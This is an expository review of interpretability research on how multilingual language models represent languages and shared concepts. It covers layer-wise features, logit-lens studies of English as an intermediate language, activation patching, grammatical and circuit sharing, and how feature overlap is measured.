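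Adding the missing features restored the right answer. In another test, even the most balanced model failed on the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all", and strengthening a group of "say sports" features corrected the error. These repairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked. Strengthening "say sports" features enough would probably produce "sports" whatever had gone wrong.

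They also trained the models further on one language at a time (Arabic, Chinese or German), updated the transcoder to match, and looked for the features whose directions had changed most. The largest changes were in the late layers. In the last layer, the features that changed most made words in the newly trained language more likely. Features in layer 0 hardly changed, although early layers became better at joining fragments in Arabic and German and, unexpectedly, worse in Chinese.

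Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that weak late features are one cause of poor performance in these languages. That is plausible, but training may change parts of a model that weren't causing the failure. A model can improve its predictions on Arabic text just by making Arabic tokens more likely, and late features do this most directly.

### A wrong turn in the middle

Some failures occur in the middle of the model, in parts that the languages share. In *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues studied questions that need two facts in sequence, such as which city is the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Qwen2.5-7B answers "Washington" in English, but in Italian it answers "Toronto", which is not a national capital.

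The model evidently has the facts it needs, since it can use them in English. Sun and colleagues traced the neurons and attention heads behind each answer and found that many of the same neurons contributed to answers in different languages, including one that represents the United States. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But one head drew on the neurons for America when the question was in English and on those for Canada when it was in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the American neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canadian ones by as much, the model answered the Italian question with "Washington".

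They then trained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.34% to 18.64%, with gains in every language. Training the whole model on the same questions raised Japanese accuracy slightly more, but cut English accuracy from 23.02% to 12.30%.

The improvement in languages other than Japanese suggests that the training repaired something shared. It is less clear that the choice of heads mattered much, because when Sun and colleagues trained the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead, the average still rose to 17.58%, about two-thirds of the gain. The model also answers only 23% of the questions correctly in English, so misrouting specific to one language can explain only part of the errors. The study doesn't establish why the shared heads go wrong in Italian.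 Their attention depends on vectors built by earlier layers, so a weak input stage could be the original cause.

### Language identity at every depth

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) answer their title's question with "Everywhere". They found that even the shared middle layers still carry information about the input language. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, the model Andrylie and colleagues examined and one of those in which Harrasse and colleagues found the three-stage profile.

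Their first experiment used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In each of the model's 16 layers, they averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector, then averaged the sentence vectors for each language to get its centroid, or central point. In layers 1, 8 and 16, about 98–99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. In a second experiment, they trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the sentence vectors. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer.

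These results show that language is easy to recover at every depth. Martins and Dunn go further and describe language as the main factor organising the vectors, ahead of content. The centroid test can't establish that, because it largely cancels content out. Suppose that a sentence's vector is a content part c plus a language part g. The three centroids come from translations of the same sentences, so they all contain the same average content, c̄. For a Portuguese sentence, with ordinary squared distances,

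(distance to Spanish centroid)² − (distance to Portuguese centroid)² = |g_P − g_S|² + 2(c − c̄)·(g_P − g_S)

The sentence counts as Portuguese whenever the right-hand side is positive. Content affects the result only to the extent that it lies along the line between the two languages. Nearly every sentence could therefore be closest to its own language's centroid even if the content part were ten times the size of the language part. Martins and Dunn used cosine distance, which makes the algebra less tidy, but the same problem arises. Averaging over tokens makes it worse, because a language signal present at every token remains after averaging, while the meanings of individual words partly cancel.

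Another of their experiments gives some support to the three-stage picture. They collected 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and put a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French before each. The French context shifted the string's own vector much less in the first and last layers than in the middle. Martins and Dunn conclude that the outer layers identify the string's language more firmly. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that attention has had little chance to bring in the context.

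Being able to recover the language easily is also weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that best distinguish eleven languages in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and removed them from the models' vectors. A classifier trained on what was left still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every depth tested, so traces of language are evidently spread over many directions. A classifier can pick up traces too faint or scattered to have much influence on the model's next step, so its success in the middle layers does not mean those layers are language-specific in the way the last ones are.

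The decoding mechanism of Harrasse and colleagues also predicts the "Everywhere" result. If late features read the language from early features and embeddings, that information has to pass through the middle layers. The multilingual score doesn't detect it there because a transcoder describes what the MLPs compute, not everything the residual stream carries past them. Martins and Dunn's finding therefore rules out a strong version of the three-stage picture, in which the middle layers discard the input language. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which most features active in the middle layers respond to several languages while information about the input language continues alongside them. Martins and Dunn come close to this weaker version, since they do not rule out shared concepts in the middle layers and suggest describing layers as expressing language "more or less strongly".

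Some evidence suggests that the model needs this information. Punglia and colleagues edited the language directions in the middle and upper layers of Qwen2.5-7B while it solved maths problems. The edit that improved accuracy most raised it from 62.80% to 65.75%, but reduced the share of replies in the language of the problem from 99.82% to 80.58%. Because the edits also covered upper layers, this drop can't be attributed to the middle layers alone. A more direct test would weaken the language signal only in the middle layers and check whether the late language features stay active.

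## What the shared layers hold: English, grammar or neutral concepts

Even if most features in a model's middle layers respond to several languages, they could still be English features that the model also uses for other languages. A model trained mainly on English might convert a French question into something like English, work out the answer and translate it back, which people often describe as "thinking in English". Its middle layers might instead represent concepts that belong to no particular language. The difference matters to users as well as researchers, because a model that works through English may carry English speakers' assumptions into its French or Chinese replies.

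### English words in the middle of Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for English inside Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. To tell which language was more probable at a layer, they needed prompts whose next word was obvious and clearly belonged to one language. For Chinese, they found 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations.

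One prompt gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") without a translation. In the other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. At every layer, the researchers compared the probability of the Chinese answer ("花" in the translation example) with that of its English equivalent ("flower").

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2. In the largest, which has 80 layers, English led in layers 41 to 70 of the translation task and Chinese in layers 71 to 80. The English lead was less clear when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, because Chinese then rose alongside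 English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English lead shrinks when a language has its own tokens for whole words. All the Chinese words they chose were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

This looks like translation by way of English, but Wendler and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They also measured how much of the middle-layer vector affects the choice of the next token at all. Their measure, token energy, compares the vector h with the output vectors u that the unembedding uses to score tokens:

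energy(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)

A typical output vector has an energy of about 1. In the largest model, the energy stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as Chinese took over. Much of the middle-layer activity therefore points in directions that hardly affect the token scores, so the logit lens can't detect it.

Even the part that the lens does detect need not be English. Suppose that c is a direction for the concept of a flower, e a direction for English and z a direction for Chinese, all of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that the output vectors are

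u("flower") = 0.8c + 0.6e
u("花") = 0.6c + 0.8z

A middle-layer vector of 10c contains only the concept, but it still gives "flower" a score of 8 and "花" a score of 6, which makes "flower" about seven times as probable (exp(2) ≈ 7.4). If later layers add 5z, the score for "花" rises to 10 and the odds reverse. The lens would show English and then Chinese, although the vector never had an English component.

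These numbers are invented, but Wendler and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. Their data can't rule out a more literal use of English, since the lens would give the same reading in either case.

### Choosing words in running text

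Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They prompted four large models to write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's training covered 23 languages, the most of the four, while Gemma's was the least multilingual.

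Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, whereas prepositions and determiners seldom did in Llama and Aya. For example, while Llama-3.1 was writing a French passage about a boat on a lake, the English for "eau" ("water"), "lac" ("lake") and "soleil" ("sun") appeared in the middle layers, but the English for "du" and "le" did not.

This is evidence against the idea that the model drafts a sentence in English and then translates it, since a draft would presumably include the small words too. But the difference may partly come from the test. "Lac" has an obvious English equivalent, while "du" can correspond to "of the", "some" or nothing, so a search for its equivalent is more likely to fail.

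A neutral concept can look English through the lens, so the intervention that Schut and colleagues ran is more important evidence. They made steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic. For example, a vector for love is the model's activity on "love" minus its activity on "hate", and adding a multiple of that vector during a later run steers the model towards love. They tried 72 target words and counted a success when the new sentence contained the target word and was still coherent. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language.

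Differences in how well steering vectors from different languages work don't quite rule out a universal concept space, though Schut and colleagues reason that in such a space they should all work about equally well. A steering vector is estimated from a handful of sentences, and a model trained on far more English may represent a concept more accurately when it appears in English. English sentences would then give the best estimate of a direction that is itself neutral. The vectors for one concept were also fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers, though each had a part specific to its language.

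### Moving a concept between prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching instead of the logit lens. Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. Llama-2 7B translated a word such as "book" from German into Italian in the first run, and a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese in the second. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

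When they copied it at any of layers 0 to 11, the model still favoured the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it favoured "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", so the copied vector already held the output language but not the concept. At later layers, it favoured "libro", the Italian word for "book". The language and the concept therefore reach the last token at different layers, and the experimenters can change one without the other.

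This alone does not show that the concept is the same in every language. The model could hold a German version of "book" and a French version, and have a separate way of translating between each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues collected vectors for one concept from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and averaged them. They put the average in place of the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

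average = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If the two are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model struggles to translate.

The average worked better than a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which each language's errors partly cancel. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and a smaller Aya model. Llama 2 7B also defined the averaged concept about as well as it defined the word itself, or better.

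These results are strong evidence against separate versions of a concept for each language, at least for common nouns. They don't show whether the shared version is neutral or English. If Llama-2 turned "Buch" and "libro" into the same English-like vector for "book", averaging would work just as well. The language-specific errors are also consistent with English steering vectors being better estimates.

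### A model trained without English

To test directly whether shared layers need English, Harrasse and colleagues trained another 12-layer GPT-2-style model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. They then computed the multilingual score of its features at each layer, as they had for the models trained partly on English.

The average score again rose from the early layers, peaked in layers 5 and 6, and fell towards the output. English can't have been the meeting point, and none of the four languages had more training text than the others, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't depend on English or on any dominant language.

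The study by Harrasse and colleagues is less informative about what English does in a model whose training text is 90% English. Shared middle layers can form without English and still lean towards English when it dominates the training, as Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge. Schut and colleagues describe work by Zhong and colleagues (2024) on two models with substantial training in Japanese, whose middle layers look Japanese through the logit lens. The language that the middle layers seem to favour probably reflects the training text.

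### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues reached an intermediate position in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The middle-layer features were multilingual, but their connections to the output favoured English. The features for the concept "large" had stronger direct links to the English word than to "grand" or "大". The French and Chinese words depended more on additional features for producing "large" in a particular language. Some English quotation-mark features suppressed features that would otherwise have blocked the English word. In that circuit, the model would tend to produce "large" unless something switched it to another language.

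Harrasse and colleagues also found signs of this default. A dominant language has fewer features that are active on a large share of its tokens, as one would expect if the model needs less of a signal to produce that language. In some of their graphs from the model trained on 90% English, the usual group of English features in the late layers was missing.

Schut and colleagues tested the default more directly by blending the activity for one fact in two languages. For "the capital of Canada" in Dutch and English, the blend is

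α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

where α sets the share of Dutch. If both vectors contain the same representation of Ottawa plus a language part, every blend should still give the right city. Accuracy on the blends generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. But the models were inclined to answer in English.

A default of English output also explains why the logit lens shows English so readily, since the lens is applied before the late layers have added the features for another language. If shared features promote English words unless other features intervene, the lens will show English whatever the shared features represent. This explanation fits all the evidence above, including the steering results if English sentences give cleaner estimates. Such a model's bias toward English would lie wholly or partly in its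 output, so describing it as thinking in English would be wrong or overstated.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Nouns such as "book" have close equivalents in most languages, but grammar varies much more. Chinese verbs have no past-tense ending, and Turkish has no grammatical gender. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same features across languages for categories such as plural, feminine and past tense. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

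For each category and language, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the model's activity, and estimated which 32 SAE features most influenced the classifier. For some categories, the overlap between languages reached 50%, counted as shared features out of all the distinct features in both sets. For two languages, that means about 21 of the 32 features are the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar overlaps for most categories, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require training text that is balanced across languages.

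Unrelated categories also had some features in common, but fewer. On average, two categories shared 13.9% of their multilingual features. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, which makes sense because words such as the French "il" ("he") mark both.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama classifiers' accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of features shared by many languages accounts for most of the drop.

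The overlap may be somewhat too high, because the researchers trained the autoencoders mainly on English text. They checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct activity on other languages, but autoencoders trained this way are unlikely to have learned a feature used only for Finnish. A feature that influences a classifier also may not influence what the model writes, so the researchers changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed, for example, a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and it rarely affected other categories. For some categories one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change by language and category.

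Schut and colleagues see a conflict between these shared grammatical features and their own finding that function words don't pass through English. But the shared features may represent grammatical categories, while the finding about function words may concern how a model chooses the word to express them. A model could use one plural feature for many languages and still need French features to choose "les" over "des".

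### The same task in English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared circuits rather than single features, using a task that needs the same reasoning in English and Chinese. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2, in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and those later heads copy the remaining name.

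In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the same heads played the same roles in both languages. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each head was important in each language and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. As a control, they compared the English version with an unrelated English task and found a correlation of 0.48. The circuits were thus more similar for the same task in two languages than for two tasks in the same language.

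They then examined two models with the same architecture, one trained only on English and the other only on Chinese. Both developed largely the same circuit. Throughout this comparison, then, similar circuits for two languages are not enough to show that a model shares components between them. The BLOOM result is better evidence of sharing because it involved the very same heads.

Their past-tense task covers a case where the grammars differ. The English prompt, "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", calls for "walked", while in the Chinese version the model can repeat the verb unchanged. In both languages, Qwen2-0.5B needed a group of heads that copy the verb. When the researchers disabled the MLPs in the last few layers, accuracy in English fell from 97.44% to 47.44%. In Chinese, the share of prompts for which the model ranked the right verb first fell only from 25.08% to 24.19%. The model appears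 to find the verb the same way in both languages and add the English ending separately, although its weak performance in Chinese makes the Chinese result less certain.

### Agreement in 29 languages

Whether languages share circuits might depend on which languages they are or on what the grammar requires at that moment. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, using subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. Each prompt gives an infinitive and a pronoun and asks for the present tense. In Spanish, "meter" ("to put") becomes "meto" after "yo" ("I") and "metes" after "tú" ("you"). The tokenizer splits both forms after "met", so the model only has to choose the ending.

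The researchers ran the prompt with one pronoun, copied in the output of a single attention head from a run with the other, and measured how far this moved the model towards the other ending. With D as the score of the ending they wanted minus the score of its rival,

recovery = (D after copying − D before copying) / (D in the other run − D before copying)

A recovery of 0 means the head made no difference, and 1 means it accounted for the whole change. Measuring recovery for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in that language. For the 24 languages that conjugate their verbs in these tests, the average correlation between two languages' maps was 0.59. The correlations varied widely (standard deviation 0.32), so some pairs of maps had little in common.

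Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Chinese use one form of the verb for every subject. Their maps, measured with a broader score that doesn't need two competing endings, were less like those of the conjugating languages and not much like each other. English is the most useful case because it changes the verb only in the third-person singular, as in "he speaks". In all six models, the English maps were closer to those of conjugating languages when the prompts involved that form. Since the language was the same throughout, the need for agreement seems to have activated the shared heads.

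Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages divide their attention similarly, with a similarity score of about 0.93. That score means less than it seems to, because they sorted attention into just three parts (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" received most of it. Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the study treats as clearly different, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The maps are better evidence, but they come from explicit requests to conjugate a verb, which ordinary text rarely contains.

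### Shared heads, different signals

A head can matter in two languages and still respond to different information in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at that information. The score x_q · W x_k, which determines where a head attends, can be split into separate channels:

score = σ₁(x_q · u₁)(v₁ · x_k) + σ₂(x_q · u₂)(v₂ · x_k) + …

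Each channel has a strength σ and pairs a direction u at the current token with a direction v at the earlier one. A signal is what one earlier component of the model writes into one channel. The researchers kept the signals that the head needed to attend strongly to the earlier token.

Researchers traced the task with the two names through mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The components were largely the same in all four languages, but the signals were not. When the researchers grouped the circuits by similarity, the circuits divided first by sentence pattern, such as which name came first, and then by language. Some signals must therefore be common to the languages, while others are specific to one. By this measure, comparisons that only count heads, such as those of Zhang and colleagues and Gidi and colleagues, probably overstate how much of the computation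 is shared.

Closely related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits correlated with the languages' distance in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), and the results for Gemma-2 2B were similar. But four languages make only six pairs, and three of those are English with a Romance language, so a gap between English and the other three could produce much of the correlation. Franco and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

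### What is shared most and least

The figures from these studies can't be compared directly, since an overlap of 50% between features and a correlation of 0.59 between heads measure different things. The contrasts within each study are more useful, and they mostly agree. The meanings of common nouns are the best candidates for full sharing across languages, because Llama-2 translated a concept averaged over five languages better than one taken from a single prompt. Models also seem to use largely the same components in each language to process a sentence, such as by tracking who gave what to whom, though with some language-specific signals.

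Grammatical categories are the next most widely shared, mainly between languages that mark them. Function words are shared least, along with anything one language requires and another lacks, such as the English past-tense ending.

Almost all the evidence about meaning comes from simple words that translate easily. Dumas and colleagues say they did not test concepts such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A model might build this concept from shared features for forests and solitude, or it might have a feature that only German text activates.

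## Counting shared features, and whether larger models share more

Most of the evidence so far concerns words, grammatical categories and circuits that researchers chose in advance, often because they expected languages to share them. To estimate how much two languages share on ordinary text, researchers need to count every active feature, including unlabelled ones.

### Overlap on translated paragraphs

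The Anthropic team that traced the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also counted shared features. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded every feature active on at least one token. They then calculated the overlap between translations for each pair of languages at each layer, using unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

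Suppose that 200 features in one layer are active somewhere in an English paragraph, 180 in its French translation, and 120 in both. The number active in either is 200 + 180 − 120 = 260, so the overlap is 120/260, or about 0.46. More than half of each set is shared even though the overlap is below 0.5, because the 120 features make up 60% of the English set and 67% of the French one. If unrelated paragraphs overlap by 0.15, two sets of this size would have about 50 features in common (50/330 ≈ 0.15). Roughly 70 of the 120 shared features would then depend on the paragraphs having the same content.

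In Claude, the first and last layers were highly specific to each language, and the middle layers much less so. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern with their multilingual score, but a feature for commas counts as fully multilingual under that score. Comparing translations with unrelated paragraphs largely corrects for such features, because commas appear in both.

The measure doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active or where in the paragraph it is active, so a feature that responds strongly to "dog" in the English version and weakly to an unrelated word in the French version still counts as shared. Claude's translations may also follow the original more closely than a human translator's would, which would raise the overlap.

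### One language in two alphabets

Translating a sentence from English into Chinese changes its language, wording and script at once, so the overlap between the two versions doesn't show how much each change matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian to help separate these changes, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so a sentence's script can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

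The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel writing, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote a paraphrase of every sentence, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural (4% in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian). Karne then ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and compared the SAE features active at the last token. The averages over all layers were:

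| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

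In layer 31, only about 22 features were active on each text, so an overlap of 0.73 means that two texts share about 19 features, 0.39 means 12 or 13, and 0.13 means about 5. The English sentences and Russian paraphrases had nothing in common except their meaning, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that many features respond to meaning. The overlap between the sentences and their paraphrases reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

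The overlap of 0.63 between English paraphrases is also a more realistic ceiling than 1, because a translation is unlikely to overlap with the original much more than a rewording in the same language does. Relative to that ceiling, an overlap of 0.39 is substantial.

Changing the script had the smallest effect, even though the tokenizer uses about 2.0 tokens per word for Serbian in Latin letters and 2.3 in Cyrillic. This difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The overlap between the two scripts dropped sharply near the output, as one would expect if the last layers prepare text in a particular alphabet.

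Other work found less sharing between scripts. Karne cites Verma and colleagues (2026), who found that languages usually written in a non-Latin script activated a largely different set of features when written in Latin letters. Models seldom see such romanised text in training, whereas Serbian is often written in Latin letters. Features may therefore carry over between scripts mainly when the model has seen enough text in both.

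The figure for language probably doesn't apply to every pair. Serbian and Russian are both Slavic languages with many similar words, so two unrelated languages might overlap by less than 0.50 even in the same script.

### What else changes the number

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that the overlap in features between translations rises as the texts get longer. They published this in *Circuits Updates*, an informal series of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team.

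Some rise is likely even if the model represents long and short texts in the same way. Suppose that a feature relevant to both versions has a probability p of being active on any one token, independently in each language. The probability that it is active at least once in n tokens is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Among many such features, the overlap would be

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

If p is 0.05, the overlap is about 0.25 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.86 for texts of 50. The overlap is higher for longer texts because the features have more chances to appear in both, not because they are more multilingual.

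Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. Either the count included many activations that had little to do with meaning, or the model built up a fuller representation as it read more. To test these, they compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations, then did the same with the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more with their translations than the first sentences did, though both were about equally long on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last. Both results make sense if the model's activity is fairly generic at the start of a text and becomes more specific to the subject.

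Because the sentences were of similar length, this is evidence that context has an effect beyond the extra chances a longer text provides. It doesn't show how much of the original rise comes from context and how much from length, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. Comparisons between models or languages need texts of similar length, including the unrelated texts used as a baseline.

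The method of combining tokens can matter even more. When Karne took the maximum values across each sentence's tokens instead of using only the last token, the overlap was close to 1. Averaging the tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer. Using only the last token was the one method that cleanly separated matching texts from the baselines.

Dictionary size also affects the overlap. With dictionaries of about 262,000 features instead of 16,384, Karne found lower overlap throughout, though the pattern across layers hardly changed. A larger dictionary can split a general feature into narrower ones, such as separate features for dogs in English and in Russian text. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different amounts of sharing if one used a larger dictionary.

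Changing how the SAE is trained can have a similar effect. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs of the same size at each layer they studied. The first only had to reconstruct the model's activity. The second was also rewarded for using similar features on different solutions to the same maths problem, whichever language they were in. In layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the share of active features common to two languages was 15.4% with the first SAE and 40.0% with the second, even though the model itself was the same.

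Bogdanov and Huang tested whether features active in both languages did the same job in each by copying their values from a run in one language into a run in the other and measuring how much the next-token prediction changed. The special SAE reduced this change per shared feature at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but increased it at all 16 layers tested in Gemma-3-4B. Overlap can therefore be higher even when the shared features are less interchangeable between languages.

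Researchers also have to decide when a feature counts as active. Many SAEs give each feature its own threshold and set any activity below it to zero. In layer 31 of Karne's model, the median active feature was 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Raising every threshold by 10% could therefore remove about one active feature in nine. Other SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so a weak feature may drop out because others are stronger.

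A similar problem arises when researchers classify features by how often they are active in each language. Under the halfway cutoff that Andrylie and colleagues used, a feature active on 30% of French tokens would count as shared with Italian if it were active on 16% of Italian tokens, but as specific to French if it were active on 14%. They also found that features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, like the language-specific features and unlike those shared by nine or more. Sharing between two languages is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to a general representation used for all of them.

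### What a feature's label leaves out

A dictionary contains thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Karne tested whether these labels still applied when the same content appeared in another language or script.

The test started from features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a subject, such as "political leaders". If such a label fully described the feature, the feature should also have been active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was inactive.

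| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature in layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin letters, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", was inactive only on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases. Features were more often inactive on the Cyrillic version, especially in the later layers. By layer 53, this happened 1.35 times as often as with the Latin version, though the two versions differed only in their letters. The ratio was almost the same with labels from a second language model.

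The gap between English and Serbian is harder to interpret. Karne chose features that were active on the English originals and Russian paraphrases, which gave the other English and Russian versions an advantage, and therefore treats the gap as an upper limit. A feature counted as missing could also have been active earlier in the sentence, since Karne checked only the last token, or a more general feature could have taken its place. These problems don't readily explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts.

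A more likely explanation is how much text the model has seen in each language and script. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian use is in Latin letters. Failures rise as the amount of text falls, from lowest in English to highest in Serbian Cyrillic. These estimates are for the web as a whole, so they only indirectly support a claim about Gemma's training.

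Karne also examined 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the texts on which the feature was most active, but the labelled subject was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the others, the feature must have responded to the English and Russian versions for a reason that the label didn't cover. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

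A label can therefore fit a feature's strongest examples but overstate what the feature detects. Someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model might test it thoroughly in English and not notice that it often fails in Serbian. Calling a feature multilingual can mislead in the same way, since every feature in this test had already been active in both English and Russian.

### More than twice the sharing in a larger Claude

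Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

English and French have many names and word fragments in common, so a model could activate the same features on both just by recognising spellings. English and Chinese have far fewer in common, so if a larger model shares more features between them than a smaller one does, it probably represents more of the text by its meaning.

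But this compares only two models, and Anthropic doesn't name the smaller one. The models may differ in how much French and Chinese they saw in training, how long they trained, or how their tokenizers handle Chinese. Each model also needs its own dictionary, and a difference between dictionaries can by itself change the measured overlap.

### Signs of a trend in other models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They counted neurons instead of SAE features, which avoids the need for a separate dictionary for each model. A neuron here is a row or column of one of the model's parameter matrices. It counted as important for a language if removing it consistently changed the model's output on text in that language.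 The researchers then calculated

shared-neuron ratio = (neurons important in all six languages) / (average number of other neurons important in each language)

The languages were English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. If 600 neurons are important in all six, and each language has 400 others on average, the ratio of shared neurons to others is 1.5.

Removing either group badly damaged the models' ability to predict text, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The ratio rose steadily from one generation to the next, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Within sets of similar models, its correlation with performance on multilingual tests averaged 0.92. However, each set contained only a few models, and a high correlation is easy to get with three points.

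The three Qwen models are all about the same size, so size can't explain their rising ratio. Better training or more multilingual data is a more plausible explanation. The ratio is also unusually sensitive to a model's weakest language. A neuron important in every language except Swahili counts as one of the "others" in the remaining five. If a new generation of the model improves only in Swahili, that neuron may become important in all six languages and raise the ratio.

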